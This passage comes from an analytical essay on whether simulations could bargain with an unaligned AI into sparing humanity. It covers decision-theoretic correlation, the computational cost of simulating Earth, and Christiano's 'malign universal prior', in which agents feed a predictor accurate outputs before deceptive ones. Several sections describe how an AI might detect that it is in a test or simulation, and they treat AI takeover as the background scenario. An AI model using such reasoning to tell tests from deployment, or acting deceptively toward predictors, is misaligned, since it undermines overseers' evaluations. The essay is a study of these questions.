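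Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* similarly assumes that decisions are correlated only because agents may be following similar algorithms. His *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* gives each civilisation its own degree of correlation, which allows correlation to decline quickly or slowly. The right numbers are still an open question.

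The relevant similarity is between the players' reasoning about the decision. If you cooperate because of an argument about correlated choices, your choice is no evidence about what people who have never heard the argument or who reject it will do. You also can't tailor the argument to benefit yourself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who wants the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to adopt this policy. Dennis's reasoning only makes it more likely that another player, Dana, will want everyone except Dana to cooperate.

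FDT doesn't give a clear answer either. According to the FAQ, nobody has formalised it well enough to say how the logical connection between exact copies extends to near-copies, though FDT's supporters probably want it to recommend cooperating with near-copies.

Experience may never settle the dispute. An agent that defects can at most learn what others do when it defects, not what they would have done if it had cooperated, so a mistaken belief about the latter can survive any amount of evidence. Two superintelligences could agree on every mathematical fact and still keep defecting because each wrongly believed that its cooperation would make no difference to the other's choice.

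Knowing too much can also remove the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, you are about to post your decision to cooperate in the twenty-player game when a postal worker who almost always predicts players' answers correctly tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your choice now gives you hardly any further evidence about theirs, so under EDT you should defect. He has told the other players similar things, and they defect for the same reason. They would also have defected if he had told them that everyone else was cooperating.

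An EDT agent therefore benefits from knowing how its partner responds to different behaviour, but not from finding out what the partner will do. An updateless agent can avoid this problem by cooperating even after it finds out.

### What a clever agent could check

A simulated world doesn't have to be perfect to influence an agent in base reality. In Matolcsi's ten-planet example, an AI should spare humanity if its credence in being simulated is above 1/11. Suppose that this credence starts at 50%, that a fraction v of the simulations contain a flaw the AI would notice, and that base reality contains no such flaw. If the AI notices nothing wrong, its odds of being in a simulation are (1 − v) to 1, so it should still spare humanity as long as v is below 90%.

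But a clever agent can keep looking. If each check has an independent 10% chance of exposing a simulation, 22 checks that find nothing bring the odds of being in one below 1 to 10. Matolcsi's terms forbid deliberate tests, but an AI will still notice things during its ordinary work, and a more intelligent one will notice more.

To test whether it is in a simulation, the AI might measure a physical constant more precisely than anyone has before, compare old records that should agree about the same event, or look for coincidences that suggest someone arranged its history. Simulators could fill in details only when the AI looks for them, and the computation required would depend on how closely it looks. They would also have to keep those details consistent with everything the AI had already seen.

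An anomaly wouldn't prove that the AI is in a simulation, because instruments fail and records contain errors in base reality too. The AI needs to know whether anomalies are more common in simulations, but it has no set of known simulations and known real worlds to compare. So its conclusion depends partly on what it assumes about how skilled the simulators are and how much effort they would make.

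Researchers have found that current language models can often recognise when they are being tested. This is little evidence about far more capable simulators, because people usually build today's tests quickly and with much less effort to disguise them. But the finding does show that an agent can notice that part of its world looks artificial without understanding all of it.

### Changing the agent instead of the world

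Simulators could also alter the agent's senses or thoughts. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak*, a 2025 forum post, proposes simulations in which even mathematics and logic seem different. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they could stop a simulated mind from thinking of anything that would expose them. If the mind noticed an inconsistency, they could rewind it and edit it so that it didn't notice it again.

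In one example from the post, the rulers of a simulated world are old women who have mastered magic. Whenever they try to figure out how their universe works, the simulators edit their reasoning so that magic seems mathematically necessary. After a few years, the simulators reveal themselves and give the women more resources if they were kind to weaker people. The simulation is meant to influence a real AI that seems to have proved that humans always lose control. That AI could no longer fully trust its proof, because simulators might have edited its reasoning too, so Soares's argument that successful worlds are extremely rare would be less decisive.

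With this method, the simulated world can be less accurate, but the simulators need much more control over the mind inside it. One commenter doubts that anyone will ever understand a superintelligence well enough to fool every part of it. The author replies that a friendly superintelligence could do this in the far future, and that the simulated minds could be less intelligent as long as they believed they were the most powerful in their world. But if simulators can fool only less intelligent minds, a superintelligence in base reality can treat its own intelligence as evidence that it isn't simulated.

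Editing also makes a simulation less useful for prediction. If simulators keep rewinding a mind until it overlooks an inconsistency, they learn little about what the original would have done. Such a simulation is a poor model of the agent, but it might still influence that agent if the agent suspects it is in a simulation.

An agent that suspects its reasoning has been edited also has to decide which of its conclusions to trust. One reply to the post, evidently by Matolcsi, argues that an AI in total Cartesian doubt couldn't reliably infer that its simulators want it to leave something for weaker agents. That inference, like its estimate of the probability that it is in a simulation, depends on reasoning the simulators may have edited. Simulators who could make a false proof look valid could also make a bad argument for compliance look valid, so doubting everything gives the AI no reason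 to choose one act over another.

Doubting one particular belief is easier. An AI could trust its arithmetic while suspecting that someone had tampered with its estimate of humanity's chances. The post's author accepts that an AI probably can't imagine a world where 2 + 2 = 5, because it would use ordinary arithmetic to do so. The author therefore also suggests a narrower version that changes only how likely an AI takeover seems.

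The author asks for only 0.0000001% of the universe, so the AI wouldn't need to think such tampering is likely. But the author isn't sure how the AI would assign even a small probability to something it can't prove or disprove. Matolcsi would start with deals between recently separated branches of history, where an AI can still use what it knows about people. He thinks deals across different versions of logic may eventually be worth trying, but that there's a decent chance they won't work at all.

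## How much computation the simulations would need

Simulators need computation to fill in a world on demand or to rewind a mind until it overlooks a mistake. If one convincing simulation used up a galaxy's resources, nobody would run enough of them to influence an AI in base reality. Estimates of the computation needed differ by more than fifty orders of magnitude, mostly because people disagree about what the simulators would have to compute.

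### From one brain to a million centuries

Bostrom began his 2003 estimate with a single brain. Researchers had already reproduced on a computer how a small piece of retinal tissue enhances contrast, and scaling up that computation to a whole brain gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second. A second method, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Simulating the senses adds very little, because they take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second.

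For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. A computer might do this by quite different means than a brain does, so the figure isn't an estimate of what copying a brain would take. It is more relevant if the simulated humans only have to behave convincingly. Reproducing a particular person's thoughts could take much more computation.

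To cover everyone who has ever lived, Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year. That gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life, which would take between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations to simulate. Bostrom gives the range as 10³³ to 10³⁶, about ten times too low for his own inputs, but an error of that size doesn't affect his argument. One rough estimate is that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second using technology that engineers can already describe. Even at the higher figure, such a computer could run the whole mental history of humanity in about 15 millionths of a second.

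A civilisation that settled the reachable universe would have far more than one such computer. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, such a civilisation could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations in total, enough to simulate 10⁵⁸ human lives.

Suppose survivors want to run a million simulations of Earth, each covering a century and containing ten billion people. Each simulation contains 10¹⁰ × 100 × 3 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ seconds of human life. At 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, one simulation takes 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and a million take 3 × 10⁴². The planetary computer would finish in three seconds, using 3 × 10⁻⁴³ of the computation the reachable universe can provide.

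This budget leaves out the computation needed to simulate the AI. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that simulating machines might eventually take more computation than simulating nervous systems, and in a simulation of an AI takeover it probably would. Suppose that each simulated AI turns a simulated planet into a computer as powerful as a real planetary computer, and that there is no shortcut for simulating its calculations. The survivors then need a million planetary computers running for a century, or 3 × 10⁵⁷ operations. This is still only 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of the total. In Matolcsi's proposal they would also give ten planets to each of a million AIs, so they would use more planets for the rewards than for the computers, which they could reuse.

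If the simulated AI went on to settle its own universe, simulating everything it did there would take as much computing power as it had, and a single simulation could use up all the survivors' resources. They would have to end the simulation or reveal themselves well before then. This is why Matolcsi's AI has to commit before it expands.

Simulated civilisations might run simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might run more, until the computation required grew out of control. Bostrom gives a similar answer to this worry in his FAQ. He says the original simulators could limit how much computing any simulated civilisation used, or end its simulation soon after it began to use too much. He thinks that unless base reality allows unlimited computation, most civilisations may be simulated ones that never run any real simulations themselves.

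### What the low figures assume

Bostrom assumes that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the brain's activity in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. Chemicals smaller than a synapse clearly affect how people think, but in his view they affect experience only by changing the brain's computations. If the inner workings of synapses also matter, simulating each brain takes more computation. If a brain needed 10²⁵ operations per second, 100 million times Bostrom's highest figure, one planetary computer would take about ten years to simulate the million centuries. The simulations would therefore be feasible even if his estimate for brains were far too low, provided that some computation of roughly this kind is enough to produce experience.

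A simulator who wants to influence an AI may not need to simulate conscious humans. The AI is already a program, so it can run in the simulation just as it runs outside. The people around it could be what Bostrom calls shadow-people, simulated in only enough detail to keep the AI from noticing anything suspicious. He isn't sure how much less computation they would need than real people, or whether something could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If the AI studied its humans closely enough, the simulators might need a lot of computation to imitate them.

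The low figures also depend on simulators leaving out most of the physical world. The inside of the Earth needs no microscopic structure, and a distant star needs only the few properties that people can observe. When someone looks through an electron microscope, the simulators can invent a plausible image, because the viewer usually can't check it against unobserved parts of the microscopic world. Video games already create landscapes as the player reaches them. The simulators can also read every simulated brain, so they can tell when somebody is about to look at something and prepare it in time.

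Bostrom makes an exception for machines that people build to produce checkable results from microscopic processes. Computers are the clearest case, and he thinks simulators may have to represent each one continuously, down to its individual logic gates. For humans in 2003, this added almost nothing to the computation needed. An AI that fills its world with instruments and processors would leave the simulators much less detail that they could invent instead of computing.

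*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* adds that any realistic simulation of a civilisation's ancestors must be an approximation, because even an advanced civilisation couldn't reproduce every physical event in its own past. In principle, someone's mental state might therefore contain enough information to show whether they are simulated. Humans don't have the computing power to extract that information, but a superintelligence might, which is a problem for a simulator who has to deceive one.

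### Vazza's energy calculation

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) bases his estimate on physics rather than on brains. He assumes that the simulators' computer obeys the same physical laws as our universe, and asks how much information it would have to hold and how much energy that would take.

For the information, he uses the Bekenstein bound. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For the energy, he uses the minimum needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer releases its heat. He sets T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills space today.

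| What the computer simulates | Information (bits) | Energy to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth, in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | More than 100,000 suns converted entirely into energy |
| The Earth, in reduced detail | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | The Sun's output for about two minutes |

Full detail here means resolving everything down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ cm. The computer would also have to spend roughly the same energy again at every step. Vazza concludes that simulating the whole universe this way is impossible and that simulating the Earth is impossible in practice.

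In the third case, he tries to find the coarsest simulation that scientists wouldn't have noticed. Neutrinos pass through rock that stops other particles from space, and the most energetic one detected so far had an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. A particle with that energy has a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm, so he takes this as the coarsest resolution that would reproduce what the detectors found. Light crosses that distance in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, which he takes as the longest possible time step.

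Storing this coarser Earth is feasible, but running it is not. Every bit needs about 2.4 × 10³¹ operations for each simulated second. Vazza gives the simulators the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a tiny black hole, and finds that it manages between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second. One simulated second would then take between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 1 million to 100 million years. (The paper converts the first of these to 14 million years, which is ten times too high.)

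The simulators could run the world slowly without the people inside noticing, but even at the faster speed, simulating a century would take about 300,000 times the present age of the universe. Using more processors in parallel wouldn't help, because they would have to share the same energy and each would run more slowly. Quantum computers wouldn't help either, because Vazza's limits apply to any physical device.

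He also considers a longer time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. One simulated second would then take between about a minute and a few hours, so a patient civilisation could simulate a century in a few thousand to a million years. He still rejects this case, because the simulation would need the power of a bright quasar, all supplied to a microscopic black hole.

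Multiplying Vazza's number of bits by the number of steps gives about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second of the coarser Earth. Ten billion human brains need at most 10²⁷ operations per second. All the 10⁸⁵ operations available in the reachable universe would simulate that Earth for about four minutes.

### Computing physics or computing experience

Like Vazza, Bostrom doubts that anyone could simulate every particle. He wrote in 2003 that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. He replies in the FAQ that critics like Vazza miss the point, because simulators need to reproduce only what observers would notice. He adds that even if complete simulations are possible, simulators could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones with the same amount of computation, so someone in a simulation is probably in a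 simplified one.

In the conclusion to the published version of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza accepts that physics can't rule out a simulation of one person's brain in which everything else is a hallucination. But he argues that for many people to experience the same world consistently, the simulators need a consistent model of it. Once those people do physics experiments, the model "quickly escalates" into an Earth detailed down to very small scales.

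Edge and Brown (2026) responded with a commentary in the same journal. In an essay about the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts this escalation without arguing for it. A simulated electron has to produce the right photon when somebody looks, but the simulation doesn't have to compute the Earth's interior while nobody is measuring it. Vazza wrote on social media that he stood by his paper.

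I think Edge and Brown are right about the neutrinos. Scientists observe a neutrino's passage through the planet only as a pattern of light in a detector, and a simulator could generate that pattern directly, with the right statistics, without simulating the passage itself. The computation needed would then depend on how many measurements people make and how thoroughly they compare them, rather than on the number of cells 10⁻²¹ cm across that fit in the Earth. But nobody has calculated how much computation it would take to keep all those measurements consistent. The low estimates include only brains, on the assumption that the rest is negligible. That is plausible for humans but much less certain for an AI that measures everything it can.

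Vazza's figures are also high because he uses the Bekenstein bound, which gives the most information that the Earth's energy could hold in any arrangement. Describing the actual planet may take much less information. Vazza notes that his earlier work described how the large-scale structure of the universe evolves using fewer than 10¹⁸ bits, but he doubts that a similarly short description is possible for a simulation that has to be right at every scale. His energy estimates, unlike his speed estimates, also depend on erasing bits. Computers can avoid some of this energy use with reversible operations, but he argues that they would still have to erase bits to correct errors.

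The simulators may also have different physics. Vazza tested this by generating a million imaginary universes with the same laws as ours but random values for six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. In some of them, a civilisation could simulate the coarser Earth in real time using about as much power, relative to its surroundings, as a nuclear reactor produces. The constants in those universes had to differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and he doesn't claim that anyone could live there. He thinks science can't test universes with entirely different laws, just as a character in Pac-Man couldn't work out from its maze that the people running the game have gravity and a third dimension.

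This possibility matters for an AI wondering about simulators in general. It doesn't help Matolcsi's proposed deal, in which the simulators are people in another branch of our history and so have our physics. They would have to simplify the world they simulate, and they might have to keep the AI from looking at it too closely.

### Why a simulated agent can't simulate its simulator

An AI in a simulation has at most a fraction of its host's computing power, because the host has to carry out every step of the AI's thinking along with everything else in the simulated world. If the AI gets 1% of that power and there is no shortcut, it needs 100 seconds to reproduce one second of the host's computation, and by then the host has run for another 99 seconds.

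Memory imposes a similar limit. A host with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states. If the AI has only m of those bits, it can represent at most 2ᵐ states, so it must treat many different states of the host as the same. According to *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), a computer can't simulate the whole universe that contains it at full scale, but the contradiction disappears if the simulation leaves out the computer itself.

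*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2024) showed that this limit comes from finite resources, not from logic. Wolpert assumes that a computer could calculate everything that happens in a universe, and that the universe can contain a computer that can run any program and whose memory can always be extended. He then uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can work with a complete description of itself without an infinite series of copies. Such a universe could therefore contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself.

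The simulated version would run more slowly and fall further behind over time. It couldn't run ahead, because then someone could look up what they were about to do and do something else. So even with unlimited memory, an AI that simulated its simulators completely would learn what they had decided only after they had decided it. Wolpert doesn't ask whether the laws of our universe would allow anyone to build such a computer.

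He also uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about simulations are undecidable. By this theorem, no single method can determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. An AI that somehow obtained its simulators' code would therefore have no method that always works for determining whether such code ever gives a reward. It might still find the answer for the particular program it had, especially if that program was simple.

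*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes much further, arguing that no computer could simulate our universe because a complete theory of physics must contain truths that no algorithm can derive. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidability limits what we can prove about a process, not whether a computer can run it. That seems right. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule determines which cells on a grid are alive at each step. Any laptop can apply the rule, even though some questions about what eventually happens on the grid are undecidable. Our universe would be impossible to simulate only if its step-by-step behavior were something no ordinary computer could calculate, and nobody has found evidence of that.

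The AI can bargain with its simulators without simulating them, just as you can predict that your bank will return your deposit without knowing how its computers work or what its staff are doing. The AI can ask what people afraid of losing control of their own AI would want, and whether some of them would offer something in return for mercy. Most of what the simulators are doing, including running other simulations, is irrelevant to these questions.

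The prediction is only this easy if the simulators follow a simple rule. If their decision depends on reasoning the AI couldn't complete in a billion years, the AI has to rely on what simulators usually do. That may be enough for the AI to accept the deal, but it gives the simulators less reason to keep their side, because the AI would have made the same prediction even if this particular group were going to cheat.

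### An AI modelling its creators

An AI can have more computing power than its creators because it doesn't run inside their brains. If a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, the brains of 1,000 developers perform between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Bostrom describes a design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its power supply and cooling, that would carry out 10²¹ instructions per second. It would take between 50 minutes and five weeks to perform as many operations as the developers' brains do in that year.

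The AI's main problem is a lack of data. To run those brains, it would need to know how each one was connected, which nobody has recorded, and what the developers saw and heard. At 10⁸ bits per second, one person's senses could take in up to 400 terabytes in a year, and the surviving emails and meeting notes preserve very little of this. An AI that reconstructed a developer from such records would get someone who writes similar emails but might not have noticed the same warning signs before release.

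So the AI has to rely on an abstract model here too, but it can check that model against evidence, such as what its developers wrote about promises and how they treated earlier AIs. To work out whether they would have released a treacherous AI, it might need to know only which tests they ran and what those tests could detect.

An AI's developers have its complete code and can run it whenever they like, and each test takes about as much computation as the same amount of ordinary use. But they don't have enough computing power to run whatever the AI might become after it has taken over most of the world's computers. If its later behaviour depends on reasoning that only the larger system can do, the developers can't simulate that behaviour in advance and have to predict it from the smaller system.

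### Chaos and computations without shortcuts

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting conditions soon becomes a large one. Let ε be the error in your first measurement, Δ the largest error you can tolerate, and d the time an error takes to double. Your prediction is good for a time of

d × log₂(Δ/ε).

If errors double every day, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends an accurate prediction by about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty. Predicting further ahead soon requires impossibly precise measurements, even if the calculation is easy.

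Chaos therefore prevents a later civilisation from recreating our history from incomplete records. If it started a simulation from its best guess about the weather in 1900, the simulated weather would soon differ from the real weather, and before long people would be meeting different partners and having different children. The simulators couldn't use this method to find out what a particular AI did in a world whose records are gone.

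The simulators could still simulate a world like ours. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next summer. Similarly, if nearly every AI with a certain goal would spare humanity in exchange for ten planets, it doesn't matter that the simulated AIs have different makers from the real one. Chaos is a serious obstacle only if the AI's decision depends on small details, such as which argument it considered last.

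Chaos is less of an obstacle to copying an AI than to copying a person. Two copies of a digital system that start in the same state and receive the same inputs will do the same thing, however chaotic the system is. Developers can record the inputs in a test and replay them exactly, but they can't do this for inputs the AI has yet to receive from the outside world.

Other processes are hard to predict even with perfect information, because nobody can get the result much faster than by going through every step. Suppose you put a number through a scrambling function of the kind used to protect passwords, then keep scrambling the result, a trillion times in all. Nobody knows how to find the final number without doing essentially all the work, though you can say in advance how many digits it will have, since the function always produces the same length.

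A simulator can still run a process that has no computational shortcut, but it has to do the full computation. A weaker party, such as an AI trying to predict its simulators or developers trying to predict a superintelligence, can't get the answer before the process produces it. As with chaos, though, this limit may apply to the details without applying to the one feature that matters.

A simulated AI could also use such computations to increase the computation needed to simulate its world. Some problems, such as factoring very large numbers, are hard to solve but easy to check. Ordinary computers have no known fast way to find the factors, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying. If the AI builds a large quantum computer and uses it to factor numbers that nobody has factored before, the simulators can't invent plausible answers. They have to find the factors themselves, stop the machine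 from working, or tamper with the AI's memory of the result.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a related argument about physics. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that the computation needed to simulate a certain quantum effect on a classical computer would grow exponentially. Finding such effects in our universe could be evidence against a classical simulation, while finding that nature avoids every state that is too hard to compute might be evidence for one. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the instrument readings. Faking them is easy unless the observer can check the result, which makes it much harder.

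An agent can also make itself unpredictable. If an AI decided whether to spare humanity by scrambling a number a trillion times and checking whether the result was even, no party with less computing power could foresee the outcome. The AI would gain nothing, because a partner who can't predict its choice has no reason to reward one choice over the other. An AI that wants such a partner to cooperate is better off deciding by an argument short enough for the partner to follow.

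## Which simulators to heed, and what they would want

An AI that makes itself predictable still has to work out who its partners are. Matolcsi's deal assumes that the simulators are people who want other people left alive. Someone else might run the same simulation and reward the AI for doing the opposite.

### Do opposite simulators cancel out?

A familiar reply to Pascal's wager is that for every god who rewards belief, you can imagine another who rewards disbelief. Similarly, for every simulator who would reward an AI for sparing humans, the AI can imagine another who would reward it for killing them. If both are equally likely and offer equal rewards, the AI has no reason to please either.

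Let p₊ be the AI's credence that its simulator rewards mercy, p₋ its credence that its simulator rewards killing, and p₀ its credence that it is in base reality. If both simulators would pay R, and sparing humans in base reality would cost c, the AI should spare them when

p₊ − p₋ > p₀c/R.

If an AI would get ten planets as a reward for giving up one to spare the humans, and it has a 50% chance of being in base reality, the probability of kind simulators has to exceed that of the opposing ones by more than five percentage points for the AI to accept. It would spare the humans if the probabilities were 30% and 20%, but not if they were 26% and 24%. So the deal can fail even if the two kinds of simulators don't cancel exactly, but it doesn't need a large imbalance to succeed.

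Simulators who reward an AI for sparing humans and simulators who reward it for killing them aren't equally likely just because we can imagine both. Simulators have to spend their own resources on rewards, so they need a motive. People who nearly lost control of their own AI have an obvious motive to reward sparing humans. It is harder to see who would reward killing them. An AI that wants Earth's matter for paperclips will take it without encouragement. A simulator who wants staples would ask for a share of the AI's resources, not for anyone's death, and an AI with a whole universe could leave one planet to the humans and fill another with staples. Most simulators with different values would therefore compete for shares, which is much less of a problem as long as each asks for very little.

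Matolcsi himself has raised a harder version of the objection. The AI has to work out that its simulators care about humans rather than octopuses or rocks, which crystalline beings elsewhere might hate to see broken. The person who proposed simulations with altered logic answered that the AI should be kind to every weaker agent, since there is room for all of them. Matolcsi replied that there isn't enough room if the AI interprets "existing agents" loosely enough, for instance to include beings that nobody has created yet.

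### Humanity's descendants and their rivals

The usual reply is that humanity's descendants, or people in closely related histories, are most likely to simulate Earth because they know it existed and care what happened there. Aliens would have to pick it out from a vast number of possible planets.

A commenter on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* objected that a normal powerful civilisation would have no reason to test AIs for kindness unless it still had an alignment problem to solve. This helps the deal in that it suggests the few who run such tests are mostly people with our problem, who want what we want. But it also suggests that such tests are rare, which harms the deal. The commenter also thought that a promise people make to influence a superintelligence is weak evidence of what the rest of the universe does.

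Matolcsi would start with recently separated branches, such as those that have split since the release of ChatGPT. He thinks the winners of the AI race in those branches, both humans and unaligned AIs, could recognise each other as natural first partners. Once they agree, they can bargain as a coalition with branches that split off earlier, and later with worlds that never shared a history with ours.

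Other candidates might run far more simulations than humans do. According to *Our Reality*, a forum post, a paperclip maximiser with thousands of galaxies would want to know what other superintelligences it might meet, to decide how much to spend on weapons. It would simulate evolved species and see what AIs they build, because there are fewer possible kinds of evolved mind than of artificial mind. Wei Dai suggests in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that if every mathematically possible universe exists, many simulations of ours are probably running in universes with much more computing power.

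Simulations make no difference to the deal if the people or AIs running them only watch, however many there are. Suppose there is one real AI, ten simulated ones whose owners would each give ten planets for sparing the humans, and 990 whose owners would give nothing either way. The AI's credence that it would be rewarded is only about 1%, but its credence that it is in base reality is about 0.1%. The ratio is still ten to one, the same as without the 990, so the AI should still spare the humans.

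Simulators in richer universes are a more serious problem if they do reward the AI, because they could offer it more than humanity's descendants could. Whether the AI should heed them depends on how much weight it gives to universes so different from its own.

### The universal prior

The most formal way to assign such weights is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It gives a probability to any finite string of symbols, such as a record of everything an agent has observed. Each program that a universal computer could run without input has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. The probability of a string is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, you compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011.

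Instead of counting copies of an observer, some writers give more weight to hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs. For an agent that may be in a simulation, a hypothesis must both describe a world and locate the agent's observations in it. The most important simulators are then those whose world has a short description and who make those observations easy to locate. They can take as long as they like to run the simulation, because a program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

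Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) compares four programs that could predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and their surroundings, the second the whole Earth, and the third our universe from the beginning. The third may be shorter than the first two because the early universe is easier to describe than a planet full of people, though it also needs instructions for finding the person's keyboard. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe is simple enough, the fourth program could be the shortest.

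Short programs often work indirectly. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any program is to type the command "exec", which takes 40 characters, and have it run ordinary Python code stored as text. If the new language had security features that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

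### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that agents inside such a detour could take advantage of anyone who relies on the universal prior. As Xu sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve. The rules of Conway's Game of Life take only a few bytes in some languages. Xu guesses that a suitable starting pattern would take about eight more, and that the whole program, including a rule for reading its output, might take 16.
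2. Over a very long time, agents with goals gain control of much of their universe.
3. They discover that their physics is simple, and infer that their universe has noticeable weight in the universal prior. They work out which parts of it a short program might read as output, such as one cell at regular intervals, and take control of those parts.
4. They look for other universes where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, particularly someone whose programming language gives their own universe a short description.
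5. They output exactly what that person has observed so far. Programs that predict the observations wrongly drop out, while theirs keeps its weight.
6. When the decision comes, they output whatever prediction will lead the person to do what they want.

A program that predicts accurately at first and deceptively later need not be longer than one that always predicts accurately. The program contains only the physics of a universe, and the agents who evolve there come up with the plan to cheat.

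This is manipulation, like the simulations a malign AI might run to mislead a predictor, and the person making the decision may get nothing in return. For bargaining, it implies that an agent weighing its possible simulators by the universal prior should pay most attention to those in the simplest universes, whose values may have nothing to do with ours.

In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy illustrates this with a fairy tale. Wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. It wants to help, but it keeps wondering why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It studies which universes produce intelligent life and what their inhabitants would simulate, and concludes that it is probably in a simulation made by people who wanted it to reach this conclusion. It decides that these people are its real summoners and sets out to serve them.

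Kosoy thinks an AI could reason like this without using the universal prior itself. It would need a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to study other universes, and hypotheses that must directly account for its own observations. The last requirement gives simulators their advantage, because an ordinary description of the world must also specify which part of it the AI is observing from, and simulators can make that part unusually easy to specify.

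A commenter replied that no such argument would persuade him to stab his family, and that an AI with similar motivations might ignore it too. Kosoy answered that the commenter might feel differently if the study of other universes had explained the precise values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. People have done terrible things because they believed a god would otherwise send them to hell. This shows that people can act on arguments about unseen powers, but, as the commenter pointed out, believers may have social reasons for what they do.

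An AI that already knows its goals has some protection, because it may have enough to gain in base reality to act as if it weren't simulated. An AI still learning its goals from humans is more exposed, because the simulators could make it think that the beings teaching it only look human and want something quite different.

### How many bits does it take to find the target?

Whether the agents can outweigh honest hypotheses depends on how many bits each side needs. Let U be the number of bits it takes to describe our universe, and L the number it takes to locate the right observations in it. An honest hypothesis takes U + L bits. The agents' universe takes U′ bits, and specifying which part of it to read takes C. They also lose some weight because they have to divide their output among many possible targets, which costs the equivalent of T bits. Their hypothesis has more weight when

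U′ + C + T < U + L.

T can be smaller than L because the agents ignore any target that doesn't matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring everything else would save the agents between 30 and 40 bits. If the two universes are equally simple, the agents win if specifying where to read their output takes fewer bits than they save.

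An honest program could make the same saving by including an instruction to look only at important decisions. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how many bits it takes to define "important", which nobody has worked out.

The agents also have to find out where their output is read from, but they can't see outside their universe. One critic imagines that they understand everything about the program that runs their universe except which steps write to the output. If there are 80 steps, each of which might write a 0, a 1 or nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and identifying the right one takes about 127 bits of information. Intelligence doesn't help, because nothing the agents can observe depends on the answer.

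Christiano replied that the agents don't have to guess just one possibility. They can ignore the possibilities they can't influence and write the same message in many places, such as the arrangement of stars and the most energetic collisions they can produce. Honest hypotheses have a similar difficulty, because the data from a camera on Earth are an obscure pattern in the underlying physics, and a program would need a great many extra instructions to read them. The agents, by contrast, can put their message wherever a short program is most likely to read it.

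The comparison with the camera is fair, so the critic can't count the 127 bits against only one side. But the camera has an advantage too, because it exists earlier in history, before the universe fills up with other conspicuous things. Christiano thinks this makes little difference. The answer, like the rest of the calculation, depends on programs that nobody has written.

### Nobody can compute the prior

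No computer can calculate the universal prior, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop, which no program can determine in every case. The agents live in a universe that a computer can run, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the prior exactly and can only look for people who use an approximation.

The argument may fail in practice because a usable approximation of the prior has to abandon programs that take too long, and anyone designing one would probably favour fast programs. Simulating a universe until life evolves, takes over and studies other universes would be very slow. The agents would therefore have almost no influence over the approximations people use, though they would influence the exact prior, which nobody can use. If an approximation ran the agents' own universe as one of its programs, the agents' simulation of that approximation would also lag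 behind it, so the moment they wanted to influence would already have passed.

One defender of the argument compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess whom the officials will trust, and take advantage of it, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. The agents could likewise reason about the approximation without running it. The defender adds that theorists often study an idealised system first and correct for the differences later.

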